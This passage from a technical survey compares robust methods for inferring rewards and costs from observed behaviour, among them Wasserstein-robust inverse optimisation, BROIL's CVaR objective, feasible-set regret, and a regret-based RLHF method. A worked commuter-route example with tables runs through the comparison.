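where Q ranges over a Wasserstein ball around the recorded pairs of signals and decisions. The risk ρ_Q can be the expected loss or the CVaR. The adversary can change both the signals and the decisions, as long as the total change stays within the radius and each decision remains feasible.

This problem is equivalent to a convex programme of manageable size when the cost is linear in x and does not depend on the signal, and the constraints are linear or similar. With a quadratic cost, even evaluating the worst case of one candidate against one record is NP-hard, so Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues minimise an upper bound on the worst case and give a condition for checking afterwards whether the bound was exact.

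### What the certificate requires

The lowest worst-case risk also serves as a certificate. If the Wasserstein ball contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − β, then with at least that probability the fitted cost's risk on new data is no higher than the certificate. This guarantee holds even if the agent's true cost is outside the class, though the certificate may then remain high however much data there is. The certificate describes how well the fitted cost explains new decisions, not how close that cost is to the true one.

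Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues prove that the ball is large enough if its radius is at least ε₀ + ε_N. The term ε₀ is a known upper bound on the Wasserstein distance between the noisy and noise-free distributions, and ε_N allows for sampling error with N independent records. They also assume that extreme values are sufficiently rare.

The sampling term shrinks very slowly when there are many variables. For the simplest Wasserstein distance, it is proportional to N^(−1/d) for large N, where d > 2 is the combined number of signal and decision variables. With 10 of each, halving ε_N takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much data. The formula for ε_N also contains constants that depend on the unknown distribution.

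The experiments therefore use cross-validation to choose the radius. They fit the cost on part of the data with several radii, find the radius that works best on the rest, and average the results over up to five splits. This is a sensible way to get good predictions, but it doesn't ensure that the radius is large enough for the theorem to apply.

### Where the Wasserstein ball helped

The first experiment by Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues used linear costs and only 10 training records. The agent chose at random among decisions whose cost was within 1 of the lowest. The comparison method, from Bertsimas and colleagues, minimises a loss that equals the suboptimality loss when the cost is linear, so here it is equivalent to the robust method with a radius of zero. Across 25 combinations of signal and decision sizes, the robust method reduced the suboptimality loss on noise-free test decisions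 by 12% to 28%. The squared prediction error fell less, and for the largest problems it was almost the same for both methods.

The robust method also predicted better than one that directly minimised the squared prediction error. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues conclude that robustness may matter more than using the right loss. But the direct method was so slow that they had to limit its search, and with more than 10 records it failed to find any solution. These computational limits may partly explain its poor predictions.

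When the researchers assumed that the same imperfect decisions came from bounded rationality, the robust method again had the lower suboptimality loss, but the comparison method usually predicted slightly better. The robust method also had the value of δ as an input and the comparison method didn't, so not all of the difference in suboptimality loss comes from the Wasserstein ball.

The second experiment simulated a shopper who chooses quantities of 10 products after seeing their prices. The observer fitted a quadratic utility function. The first number in each table cell is the suboptimality loss on new data, and the second is the squared prediction error.

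| Problem with the data or model | Bertsimas and colleagues' loss | Suboptimality loss, no ball | Suboptimality loss, Wasserstein ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy decisions, all feasible | 0.32 / 1.3 | 0.086 / 0.47 | 0.079 / 0.39 |
| Noisy decisions, some infeasible | 0.092 / 0.63 | Unbounded | 0.040 / 0.24 |
| True utility not quadratic | 0.83 / 2.8 | 0.62 / 2.4 | 0.60 / 2.2 |

The Wasserstein ball helped most when noise made some of the recorded decisions infeasible, such as a negative quantity of a product. An infeasible decision can have a lower objective value than any feasible one, which makes its suboptimality loss negative, and the ordinary fit can then lower the total loss without limit. The ball prevents this because it contains only distributions over feasible decisions. In most of these simulations, the best radius was the smallest for which the ball contained any distribution.

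The last row tests misspecification without noise, since the shopper's true utility was a sum of square roots. Here the ball reduced the suboptimality loss by only 3% and the prediction error by 8%. This misspecification is still mild, because the observer saw every variable the shopper used.

### Demonstrators with different priorities

A record often combines decisions by people who weigh the same goals differently, so a single set of weights fitted to all of them can fail to describe any of them. Dong and Zeng (2020), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Inverse Multiobjective Optimization*, assume that each person has several objectives and makes a Pareto-optimal decision, one where no other decision would improve one objective without worsening another. The observer doesn't know how any individual weighs the objectives, and tries to learn the parameters of the objectives.

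The loss is the squared distance from a recorded decision to the nearest Pareto-optimal one. There are usually infinitely many Pareto-optimal decisions, so Dong and Zeng approximate them by choosing weightings in advance and calculating the best decision for each. They then minimise the worst-case expected loss over a Wasserstein ball around the recorded decisions.

This approach needs no assumption about how priorities vary between people, but it requires a list of their objectives. If the analyst records both speed and comfort, and one route is faster while the other is more comfortable, either choice is Pareto-optimal. The method can then fit commuters with any trade-off, but the analyst learns nothing about which trade-off they prefer. If comfort is missing from the list, a commuter who takes a slow, comfortable route appears to have made a mistake.

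The loss is not convex, so Dong and Zeng solve the problem by building a list of worst cases. They fit the parameters against the decisions on the list, search near each record for the decision that most violates the current worst-case limits, add any violating decisions to the list, and fit again. The algorithm stops once the largest violation is below a chosen tolerance. They prove that it stops after a finite number of rounds, and it took eight in their portfolio example.

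They also prove that with N records, the fitted parameters' worst-case loss exceeds the lowest possible worst-case loss by at most a constant divided by √N. The constant is large. If all recorded and feasible decisions lie within distance 1 of the origin, the loss can't exceed 4, but the bound stays above 4 until there are more than 9,000 records. The bound is relative to the best parameters for the chosen radius, so with a fixed radius the fit may not approach the true parameters even with unlimited data.

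In a simulated problem with two quadratic objectives, the robust method predicted new decisions better than the ordinary one, especially with few records. But Dong and Zeng report results for the radius that gave the lowest prediction error, which an analyst couldn't identify from the training data alone, so the comparison is biased towards the robust method.

The other test used 20 simulated investors who chose among eight stocks by trading off expected return against risk. The observer tried to infer the expected returns of four of the stocks from portfolios rounded to the nearest thousandth. The robust method estimated the best achievable combinations of risk and return more accurately.

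### Robust decisions after an ordinary fit

*Conformal Inverse Optimization* (Lin, Delage and Chan, 2024) gives an example in which a perfect fit leads to poor decisions and a Wasserstein ball doesn't help. One can interpret it as a group of managers who must each produce at least u units of output. One unit of input 1 yields one unit of output, and one unit of input 2 yields u. Both inputs have a true price of about 0.71, so the best decision is to buy one unit of input 2.

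The managers misjudge the prices, and their beliefs range evenly from all the cost being in input 1 to all of it being in input 2. If u is 10, about 94% of them buy one unit of input 2, and the rest buy 10 units of input 1. The suboptimality loss is lowest when the fitted price of input 2 is 10 times that of input 1. Both purchases cost the same at those prices, so every record fits perfectly.

At these prices, any mixture of the two purchases also looks optimal. A policy that picks one at random costs on average 3.2 more than the best decision when u is 10, and 35 more when u is 100. The excess grows without limit as u increases. Lin and colleagues show that the same prices are also a solution to the Wasserstein-robust problem, so making the estimation step robust doesn't necessarily lead to a better decision.

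Lin and colleagues keep the ordinary estimate and make the decision robust instead. The uncertainty set contains every price vector whose direction is within an angle α of the estimate, and the policy minimises the highest cost over this set. With u = 10 and α = 10°, buying 10 units of input 1 could cost as much as 2.7, while one unit of input 2 could cost at most 1, so the policy buys almost entirely input 2. They state that the excess cost vanishes as the data accumulate. Solving the example directly gives an excess of 0.06 for u = 10 and at most 0.15 for any u, which is still a large improvement.

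To choose α in general, they adapt conformal prediction, a method for building sets that contain the next outcome with a chosen probability:

1. Split the records into a training set and a validation set.
2. Estimate the parameters from the training set in the usual way.
3. Widen the uncertainty set around the estimate until it can explain the required share of the validation decisions, where explaining a decision means containing some parameters that make it optimal.

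If new decisions come from the same distribution as the old ones, the set will contain parameters that explain the next decision with about the chosen probability. Lin and colleagues use this to bound the gap between a recommended decision and the best one, measured both under the true parameters and under the parameters as the decision maker perceives them. The perceived gap matters for a ride-hailing platform, for example, because drivers may ignore a fast route that looks bad to them. In their experiments, the method performed better than ordinary inverse optimisation.

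The bound on the true cost assumes that people's beliefs are, on average, not too far from the truth. The uncertainty set has to explain what people do, but this doesn't guarantee that it contains the parameters the analyst wants.

In the commuter's case, a speed-only reward that favours slow routes explains only the 59% of days on which the commuter took the slower route. A set of rewards that must explain 90% of days therefore must also include some that favour fast routes. Unlike the narrow interval around −0.38, this set includes the correct sign, but it rules out no rewards, so a planner that optimises for the worst case over it can do no better than choose a route at random.

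## Acting on a set of possible rewards instead of one estimate

An analyst who can't tell which of several rewards is the true one can keep them all and look for a policy that does reasonably well under each. For example, suppose the analyst has narrowed the commuter's speed weight to 1.62, 1.00, 0 and −0.86, four of the weights that reproduced the old records exactly under different assumptions about comfort. The true weight is 1.00. Both routes on the refurbished network are equally comfortable, so the weight is the amount by which the faster route's reward exceeds the slower one's. The planner has to choose the probability b of taking the faster route.

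### Playing against the worst reward

Umar Syed and Robert Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, turned this kind of problem into a game. The learner picks a policy, an adversary picks the reward weights, and the learner's score is its return minus the demonstrator's:

max over π of min over w of w·(μ(π) − μ(D))

The weights are nonnegative and sum to one, so the analyst must know in advance whether each feature is good or bad. The learner can always score zero by copying the demonstrator, and a positive score means its policy is better than the demonstrator's under every allowed reward. Suppose a driver's demonstrations have feature counts of 3 for safety and 2 for speed. A policy with counts of 4 and 3 scores 1 whatever the weights, but one with counts of 6 and 2 scores 0 because the adversary can put all the weight on speed.

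Knowing the signs of the weights is essential. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) derives the version in which weights may also be negative. The adversary can then turn any departure from the demonstrator's feature counts into a loss, so the learner does best by imitating the demonstrator, matching those counts as closely as possible.

In Syed and Schapire's game, the adversary can also choose a reward that contradicts the demonstrations, because the demonstrations enter the game only through μ(D). *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (Jessie Huang and co-authors, 2018) considers only rewards consistent with the expert's behaviour, and maximises the policy's worst-case return over them rather than its worst-case margin over the demonstrator.

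Maximizing worst-case return can make a planner very cautious. If the slower route counts as zero, the commuter's planner gets a return of b·w, and the worst candidate weight is −0.86. The planner therefore maximizes its worst-case return by never taking the faster route, which forgoes a reward of 1 a day under the true weight. It would make the same choice even if −0.86 had a probability of one in a million. Brown and colleagues describe a robot that refuses to cross an unfamiliar patch of red floor in case it is lava, and a car that never merges onto a busy motorway.

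The choice also depends on which route is assigned a reward of zero, and that can't be determined from the records. If it is the faster route, the worst candidate is 1.62, and always taking that route gives the best worst-case result.

### Bayesian robust optimisation

Brown and colleagues replace the all-or-nothing set with a posterior distribution over rewards, in a method they call BROIL. The analyst starts with a prior over the reward weights and updates it using the Boltzmann likelihood of the demonstrations. A Markov chain Monte Carlo sampler, a random walk that visits rewards in proportion to their posterior probability, then supplies N candidate rewards. Each sample i has probability pᵢ, usually 1/N, and the policy has performance ψᵢ under it. BROIL chooses the policy that maximises

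λ·(average of ψ) + (1 − λ)·CVaR(ψ)

Here CVaR is the average of ψ over the worst fraction α of the posterior. (Brown and colleagues use α for the remaining fraction, so their 0.95 is 0.05 here.) At λ = 1 the policy is optimal for the mean reward, and at λ = 0 it is optimal for CVaR alone. Value at risk, a better-known measure, is the cutoff where the tail begins. Brown and colleagues reject it because it ignores how bad the cases beyond the cutoff are and is NP-hard to optimise.

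With a finite sample, the worst fraction may end partway through one candidate's probability. The following formula handles that case:

CVaR(ψ) = max over σ of { σ − (1/α)·Σ pᵢ·max(0, σ − ψᵢ) }

The best σ is the cutoff. Suppose the analyst gives the commuter's four weights, from highest to lowest, probabilities of 20%, 40%, 20% and 20%. For a planner that always takes the faster route, the worst 40% consists of −0.86 and 0. Setting σ to the cutoff, 0, gives 0 − 0.2 × 0.86/0.4 = −0.43, the average of those two values.

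The return is linear in the occupancy measure η, so the whole problem is a linear programme. Its variables are η, the cutoff σ, and a shortfall zᵢ for each sampled reward:

maximise λ·Σ pᵢψᵢ + (1 − λ)·(σ − Σ pᵢzᵢ/α)

subject to zᵢ ≥ σ − ψᵢ, zᵢ ≥ 0, η(s,a) ≥ 0, and, for every state s,

Σₐ η(s,a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′,a′)·η(s′,a′)

where p₀ is the distribution of starting states and the last sum runs over all previous states and actions. The final constraint is the usual balance condition on visits. Dividing η(s,a) by the total for state s gives the policy. (The standard form printed in the paper's appendix has the wrong sign before the z term, which would make the problem unbounded.)

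Solving a problem with 3,600 states took about two minutes on a laptop once the reward samples were available. Getting the samples can take longer, because the sampler must solve a decision problem for every reward it proposes.

The analyst can set ψ to the return itself or to what Brown and colleagues call baseline regret, in which ψᵢ is the policy's return minus the demonstrator's under the same reward. Baseline regret is Syed and Schapire's margin with a posterior probability attached to each reward. Under the plain return, a reward that heavily penalizes every action falls in the tail even if it doesn't affect which policy is best. Subtracting the demonstrator's return removes any penalty that both policies share.

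The posterior contains only the information in the data and the prior. All four commuter weights fit the old records equally well, so their posterior probabilities equal their prior probabilities.

### CVaR as a worst case over posteriors

Since optimising CVaR amounts to solving a DRO problem, BROIL is itself a distributionally robust method. For a fixed policy, the dual of the linear programme for CVaR is

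CVaR(ψ) = min over q of Σ qᵢψᵢ, subject to Σ qᵢ = 1 and 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ pᵢ/α

The qᵢ are the multipliers on the constraints zᵢ ≥ σ − ψᵢ. Because σ can take any value, its total coefficient, 1 − Σ qᵢ, must be zero, so q is a probability distribution. The objective subtracts pᵢ/α for each unit of zᵢ, so qᵢ can be at most pᵢ/α. An adversary therefore reweights the posterior, moving as much probability as these limits allow to the rewards under which the policy does worst.

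For the commuter with α = 0.6, no probability can rise by more than a factor of 1.67. The worst case for the faster route raises the probabilities of the weights −0.86 and 0 from 20% to 33.3% each, puts the remaining 33.3% on 1.00, and puts none on 1.62. The average weight is then 0.047, so the planner narrowly favors the faster route. With α = 0.4, the worst case puts 50% on each of the two lowest weights. The average is then −0.43, so the planner takes the slower route.

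The full objective mixes the original probabilities with the adversary's, so each reward's weight is between λ and λ + (1 − λ)/α times its posterior probability. At λ = 0.5 and α = 0.05, these multipliers are 0.5 and 10.5. The adversary can't add a reward that is missing from the sample. With 2,000 samples and α = 0.01, the tail contains only 20 rewards, so its average can be a noisy estimate.

The game is linear for both players, so the robust policy is also one of the optimal policies for a single reward, the average of the possible rewards under the adversary's final weights. The method differs from ordinary IRL in how it arrives at that reward.

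### What the BROIL experiments found

Brown and colleagues first used BROIL without demonstrations, on a problem in which a factory decides at each of four stages of a machine's life whether to replace parts. Doing nothing costs little on average but carries a small risk of a very high cost that grows as the machine ages. They drew 2,000 rewards from the prior and set α = 0.01. The policy optimized for the mean reward never replaced parts. The policy optimized for CVaR alone sometimes replaced them at stages two and three and always at stage four. Policies for intermediate values of λ had a slightly lower expected return than the mean-reward policy but a much better CVaR.

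The other test used a grid of red and white squares and a single demonstration that stayed on white. The demonstration suggested that red was worse, but not by how much, and it didn't show what to do in the top right of the grid, where the shortest way out crossed red squares. The policy for the mean reward took that route. At λ = 0 and α = 0.05, the baseline-regret version avoided red completely, while the version based on plain return crossed one red square because some sampled rewards penalized white squares too.

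BROIL had better average and tail performance than maximum-entropy IRL and a linear-programming version of Syed and Schapire's game. However, Brown and colleagues measured both over the same posterior that BROIL optimised, which favours BROIL. They also allowed negative weights in Syed and Schapire's game, so that method could do no better than match feature counts.

The linear programme needs a finite number of states and a known transition rule. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, remove both requirements by improving the policy in small steps:

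1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Score every trajectory under each of the N rewards, and average the scores to estimate ψᵢ.
3. Find σ by trying each ψᵢ as the cutoff.
4. Make actions that did well more likely, multiplying the importance of each reward by λ + (1 − λ)/α if it is in the tail and by λ otherwise.

This takes more computation than ordinary policy-gradient training but no more interaction with the environment.

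In one test, a simulated robot had to collect trash without entering a grey border. It learned from three pairs of demonstrations that a person had ranked. In another test, a robot arm had to reach a target, sometimes past a region that none of its demonstrations had entered. The table compares three policies, each of which optimised a different summary of what the rankings showed about the reward.

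| What the policy optimised | Trash collected | Steps in the grey border | Steps at the arm's target | Steps in the unknown region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-likelihood reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 16.8 | 28.4 |
| Mean reward | 1.6 | 1.2 | 94.5 | 13.5 |
| Mean and CVaR | 8.4 | 0.1 | 102.0 | 1.7 |

The maximum-likelihood reward gave the trash robot a small bonus for being on white ground, since the better demonstrations included more time there. Javed and colleagues suspect that the robot collected this bonus instead of looking for trash. Many of the sampled rewards penalized white ground, so the robust policy couldn't rely on staying there for reward.

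The arm results are less conclusive. The number of steps at the target varied so much between episodes that the gap between 94.5 and 102.0 means little. The demonstrations also contained no evidence about the unknown region, so treating fewer steps there as better assumes that the arm should avoid it.

The trash figures are for the best of several values of λ, and someone who didn't know the true reward couldn't have picked that value. Very low values did badly in a navigation task, where training at λ = 0 produced a policy with a lower average and a worse tail than training at λ = 0.2. Javed and colleagues attribute this to the abrupt cutoff between rewards that count and those that don't.

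### The worst case without a posterior

Some analysts will not want to assign probabilities to rewards that the data can't distinguish. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) instead uses the feasible set, which contains every reward that satisfies all the feedback. Demonstrations, comparisons of trajectories and comparisons of policies each define a set of compatible rewards, and the feasible set is the intersection of these sets.

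The analyst then states what the reward is for. An application has a list of possible outputs x and a loss L(r,x), the cost of output x if the true reward is r. The robust output solves

min over x of max over feasible r of L(r,x)

The minimum is a guarantee that holds whichever reward in the set is the true one. Lazzati and Metelli call it the uninformativeness of the feedback for that application. If the minimum is too high, the analyst needs more feedback or must accept a weaker guarantee.

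Their algorithm covers one application, estimating how much better one policy is than another. It finds the lowest and highest differences in return over the feasible set of rewards and reports the midpoint. In a simulated road problem with six pieces of feedback, the difference could be anything from −0.62 to 1.02, so the feedback didn't determine which policy was better. The midpoint, 0.20, could be wrong by at most 0.82, half the worst possible error of 1.64 from using an arbitrary feasible reward. The true difference was 0.39.

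In planning, L is regret, and the policy with the lowest worst-case regret can differ from the one that is optimal for the midpoint. The commuter's weights run from −0.86 to 1.62, so the robust estimate is their midpoint, 0.38. A planner that optimises this estimate always takes the faster route, and its worst-case regret is 0.86. To minimise worst-case regret, the planner should instead take the faster route with probability b, chosen so that 1.62(1 − b) equals 0.86b. This gives b = 0.65 and a worst-case regret of 0.56.

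With a finite list of rewards, minimising worst-case regret is another linear programme. The first step is to compute the best return under each reward. The programme then finds the occupancy measure that minimises the largest shortfall from these values. The problem is much harder over a continuous set of rewards, because regret is convex in the reward and finding its maximum may require checking every corner of the set.

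### Averaging over the feasible set

Average regret is far easier to minimise. The best return under each reward doesn't depend on the policy the analyst chooses, so minimising average regret means maximising average return, which is the same as planning for the mean reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, use this fact to avoid both the optimism of picking any feasible reward and the caution of planning for the worst case.

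The mean depends on how one weights the rewards. A common choice gives equal weight to every reward with entries between −1 and 1, but this favours some policies before any data arrive. Suppose an agent can go left and collect one payment, or go right and choose between two payments, with all three drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. The best payment is on the right two thirds of the time. Each of the two policies that go right is therefore optimal with probability 1/3, and each of the two that go left, which differ only in what they would choose on the right, is optimal with probability 1/6.

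Lazzati and Metelli change the limits on the rewards so that every policy the demonstrator might show has equal weight. This weighting is not entirely neutral, because someone who believes the rewards are independent should expect the demonstrator to go right more often. Lazzati and Metelli don't claim that real rewards follow their distribution.

The new limits give the mean reward, or centroid, a simple formula. Any reward can be written as

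r(s,a) = A(s,a) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a)V(s′)

where V is the optimal value of a state and A is the advantage, the value of an action minus the value of its state. In the causal-entropy model with its noise scale set to one, A(s,a) equals log π(a|s), so the demonstrator's policy determines it. The V terms are potential shaping, which the policy can't reveal. The limits treat positive and negative values of V equally, so these terms average to zero and the centroid is log π(a|s).

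Rawat and Rust used this reward as their example of one that contains nothing beyond the policy. In simulated grids where each arrow now moved the agent in the opposite direction, an agent following a policy planned with centroids still tried to repeat the demonstrator's actions. It would press "right" where the demonstrator had, although this now moved it left. Repeating the actions may be a reasonable default when nothing else is known, but it doesn't help an analyst who thinks the demonstrator cared about the destination.

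### Several imperfect demonstrators

A feasible set can also come from demonstrators who don't fit any behavioural model, as long as the analyst can say how far from optimal each one might be. In Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, demonstrator k comes with a declared bound εₖ. A reward r is feasible if one can find a value v(s) for each state such that

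v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a)v(s′) for every state and action

(1 − γ)·(average of v over starting states − return of demonstrator k) ≤ εₖ for every k

The first condition makes v at least as high as the best achievable value, and the second keeps every demonstrator within the declared distance of it. All the conditions are linear. Each new demonstrator adds another condition, so the set of possible rewards can shrink but never grow.

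Maximum-likelihood estimates depend on how often people take each action. If 19 of 20 people don't know about a shortcut, their routes count as evidence against it in an ordinary fit. Kim and colleagues tested this in a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew about only one. They scored the truly optimal policy under the inferred reward and measured how far it fell short of the best policy for that reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from one to 20, the shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with the feasible-set method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with maximum-entropy IRL.

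They also trained a small language model on arithmetic tasks with five tools, using demonstrators who each knew how to use one of them. The learned reward ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time, compared with 32% for maximum entropy and 50% for a constant reward.

These results depend on the declared bounds. A bound that is too tight can exclude the true reward. The suggested remedy is to start with loose bounds and tighten them while checking validation performance, but this requires some way to measure performance.

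Kim and colleagues also finish by selecting a single reward, the one that most separates the demonstrators from a poor baseline policy. They do this partly because a constant reward is always feasible and makes every policy look optimal. An analyst who minimised worst-case regret over the set wouldn't need to exclude the constant reward, because every policy has zero regret under it.

### Regret for rewards learned from human feedback

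The same choice between value and regret arises in training language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) starts from a finding by Gao and colleagues that the reward model's score keeps rising with training while a stronger measure of quality peaks and then falls. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of incomplete rewards had the same rise and fall.

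Wang and colleagues put a Wasserstein ball around the learned reward. Expected performance depends only on the mean score of each response, so for one prompt the ball reduces to a simpler set. In the version their algorithm uses, this set contains every list of scores whose absolute differences from the learned scores r̂ sum to at most δ.

For a policy that gives response i probability πᵢ, the worst adversary spends the whole budget on raising one response's score. If it raises response i, the best policy would earn r̂ᵢ + δ, while the chosen policy earns π·r̂ + δπᵢ. The worst-case regret is therefore

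δ + max over i of (r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ) − π·r̂

The policy is most vulnerable to a response with a high score and little probability. The best policy has what Wang and colleagues call a water-filling structure. For a chosen level t, it assigns a probability of (r̂ᵢ − t)/δ to each response that scores above t, and assigns any remaining probability to the top-scoring response.

Suppose three responses score 1, 0.8 and 0, and δ = 1. At t = 0.4, the regret policy gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and its worst-case regret is 0.48. Always giving the top response would raise the worst-case regret to 0.80. Maximising worst-case value over the same set gives the two best responses probability 0.5 each, even though their scores differ, and has a worst-case regret of 0.60. With a very small δ, the regret policy always picks the top response, and as δ grows it approaches equal probabilities for all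 responses.

A language model has too many possible responses to list, so Wang and colleagues approximate the solution by adding a small bonus to the learned score during training. Their model's score on a separate, stronger reward model peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO, two standard training methods, and 0.79 for the worst-case-value method. These peaks show how good each model could get, but someone without the stronger reward model wouldn't know when to stop training.

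### Leaving reward shaping out of the set

Human comparisons also don't determine the zero point of the reward. Scores of 1, 0.8 and 0 for one prompt predict the same choices as scores of 11, 10.8 and 10. However, the distance that defines the ball above puts these two lists 30 apart, because each of the three scores differs by 10. An uncertainty set that ignored this difference would treat two lists as identical whenever adding a constant to every score in one gave the other.

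Subtracting the same constant from every score does not affect worst-case regret, but it makes worst-case value meaningless, because the adversary can choose as large a constant as it likes.

The same argument applies to potential shaping in a sequential problem, because shaping never changes regret in the original environment. An analyst can therefore ignore shaping when measuring the distance between rewards, as the STARC distance does, and use the radius only for differences that affect the ranking of policies. To optimise a worst-case value over such a set, the analyst must measure returns relative to a fixed policy, such as the demonstrator's.

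This works only if the shaping also cancels in the environment where the policy will run. If it doesn't, worst-case regret is unbounded unless the analyst bounds the rewards. Lazzati and Metelli point out that the usual bounds, −1 and 1, introduce a bias that nobody has worked out.

### Choosing between the criteria

For the commuter, the criteria lead to three different policies. The table measures value relative to always taking the slower route.

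| Policy | Average value | Average over the worst 40% | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always slower | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.62 |
| Faster with probability 0.65 | 0.36 | −0.28 | −0.56 | 0.56 |
| Always faster | 0.55 | −0.43 | −0.86 | 0.86 |

Averaging over the possible rewards suits an analyst who has credible probabilities and makes many small decisions, because gains and losses even out. It also makes planning as easy as with a single reward. But it can lead to rare disasters. In one of Javed and colleagues' tasks, a robot could cross terrain that was worth 5 on average but had a 5% chance of being worth −500.

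CVaR gives such cases more weight without making the decision depend entirely on the least likely one. It still needs probabilities, though the adversary's reweighting allows for some error in them. The analyst should choose α and λ based on the stakes before seeing the results, since data on past behaviour can't show how much risk is acceptable.

Worst-case value makes sense when a reward of zero has a real meaning, as in the treatment example, where a wrong treatment was worth 0 under every distribution. It would also suit a route planner that must never leave the commuter worse off than on the slower route. Rewards inferred from choices usually have no meaningful zero.

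Worst-case regret suits a feasible set well because it doesn't require probabilities or a shared zero point. But the most extreme candidates determine the policy. The commuter's highest speed weight, 1.62, comes from assuming a comfort weight of 2. If the analyst added a candidate with a comfort weight of 4, the highest speed weight would be 3.62 and the planner would take the faster route with probability 0.81.

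An analyst with rough probabilities can reduce this sensitivity by applying CVaR to regret. The analyst computes the best return under each sampled reward and uses the policy's shortfall from it as the performance measure in BROIL's linear programme. In the commuter example with α = 0.4, this selects the faster route every day, with an average regret of 0.43 over the worst cases, whereas CVaR of value selects the slower route. Because demonstrations rarely determine a reward's zero point, the regret version is the better default for rewards learned by IRL, provided the true reward is among the candidates.

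## What the guarantees cover and what they do not

Each robust method's guarantee covers a particular quantity, which may not be the one the analyst needs. "Robust" can refer to at least four kinds of guarantee.

| What the guarantee bounds | Conditions it needs |
|---|---|
| The loss in predicting new behaviour | The ambiguity set contains the distribution of the new behaviour |
| The gap between the policy's value and the demonstrator's | The true reward depends only on the recorded features, and the policy matches the demonstrator's counts of them in the same environment |
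| The worst-case value or regret of a policy | The set contains the true reward, and the policy runs under the assumed transition rule |
| The distance between the inferred and the true reward | The class contains the true reward, the demonstrator departs from the behavioural model only in ways the model tolerates, and the distance ignores differences that behaviour can't reveal |

Only the guarantee in the last row concerns the reward itself, and none of the others implies it.

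With a fitted speed weight of −0.38, the model predicts the commuter's choices on new days on the old network as well as any speed-only model could, although the true weight is +1. Even an observer with perfect records cannot identify the true cost function, because any increasing transformation of it leads to the same decisions. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues conclude that the observer can at best learn which decisions are optimal for each signal. They also define a loss that compares the candidate cost directly with the true one, but researchers can calculate it only in simulations, where the true cost is known.

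A guarantee on a policy's value can hold even if the reward is unknown. For example, a policy that copies the demonstrator exactly has the same value as the demonstrator under every reward function.

A regret guarantee works by hedging. The planner that takes the faster route with probability 0.65 has a regret of at most 0.56 for any speed weight from −0.86 to 1.62. The two ends of that range rank the routes in opposite orders, and the guarantee holds whichever is right.

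An analyst who wants a reward can instead choose the one with the smallest worst-case distance to the true reward. This is the centre of the smallest ball that contains every feasible reward, and Lazzati and Metelli point out that it may not be feasible itself. If only speed weights of +1 and −1 fit the data, the centre is zero, which doesn't fit.

### The cost of an omitted reward term

Suppose the true reward is w·φ + h, where h is the unrecorded part and its size never exceeds η. (Here η is a single number, not the occupancy measure.) A learner's policy π has feature counts within a distance ε of the demonstrator's. The difference in true value between π and the demonstrator's policy π_D then has two parts:

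J(π) − J(π_D) = w·(μ(π) − μ(π_D)) + H(π) − H(π_D)

H(π) is the expected discounted sum of h under π. The part that involves w is at most ‖w‖ε in size, because the product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths. The size of H(π) is at most η + γη + γ²η + …, which equals η/(1 − γ), and the same limit applies to H(π_D). In the worst case the two have opposite signs, so

|J(π) − J(π_D)| ≤ ‖w‖ε + 2η/(1 − γ)

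With η = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the last term is 2. More demonstrations and better optimisation can reduce ε to zero, but they do not change this term. A loss of 2 is small if the recorded features give a reward of 1 at every step, for a total of 100, but it is twice the value of the whole task if the only reward is 1 on completion.

A learner can lose the full amount. For example, a road might have two lanes of equal length and speed, where the quiet lane adds 0.01 to the true reward at each step and the noisy lane subtracts 0.01. The demonstrator always drives in the quiet lane, and the learner always drives in the noisy one. If the recorded features omit noise, the two drivers have identical feature counts, but their true values differ by exactly 2.

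For the commuter, comfort adds or subtracts 1 for each route, and each day is a separate decision, so η = 1, γ = 0 and the limit is again 2. A policy that takes the faster route on a random 41% of days matches the commuter's recorded speed. On the old network, its daily reward is 0.44 lower than the commuter's because it ignores comfort when choosing which days to take the faster route.

Matching the recorded features therefore guarantees performance only for rewards built from those features. Outside knowledge about h can tighten the limit on the loss. If the two lanes differ in noise on only ten steps of the trip, the omitted term can add at most 2 × 10 × 0.01 = 0.2 to the loss.

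### A set that excludes the true reward

A worst-case guarantee holds only for the rewards in the set. Suppose an analyst is sure that the commuter's speed weight is between −0.86 and zero. Always taking the slower route then has a worst-case regret of zero. But the true weight is +1, outside that range, so on the refurbished network this policy loses 1 a day.

Removing rewards from a set cannot raise the worst-case regret. A low worst-case regret may therefore mean that the analyst has good evidence, or only that the set is too small.

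The usual ways of choosing the radius don't prevent this. For a share estimated from n independent days, a KL radius of about 1.92/n gives 95% confidence that the ball contains the true share. The earlier intervals showed that the set contains the true speed weight only if the radius is at least 0.193. If an analyst assumes that comfort is unrelated to speed and uses the 1.92/n rule to set the radius for comfort, the set therefore excludes the true weight once there are more than about 10 days of data.

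| Days recorded | Radius from the sampling rule | Radius needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.019 | 0.193 |
| 10,000 | 0.00019 | 0.193 |

The radius is ten times too small after 100 days and a thousand times too small after 10,000 days, because more data shrinks the set around the wrong assumption.

Cross-validation has the same weakness, because the held-out days come from the old network and so give the analyst no reason to choose a larger radius. The certificate for Wasserstein inverse optimisation allows for differences up to a known size between recorded and actual decisions, but the records can be perfectly accurate even when the decisions serve a hidden aim.

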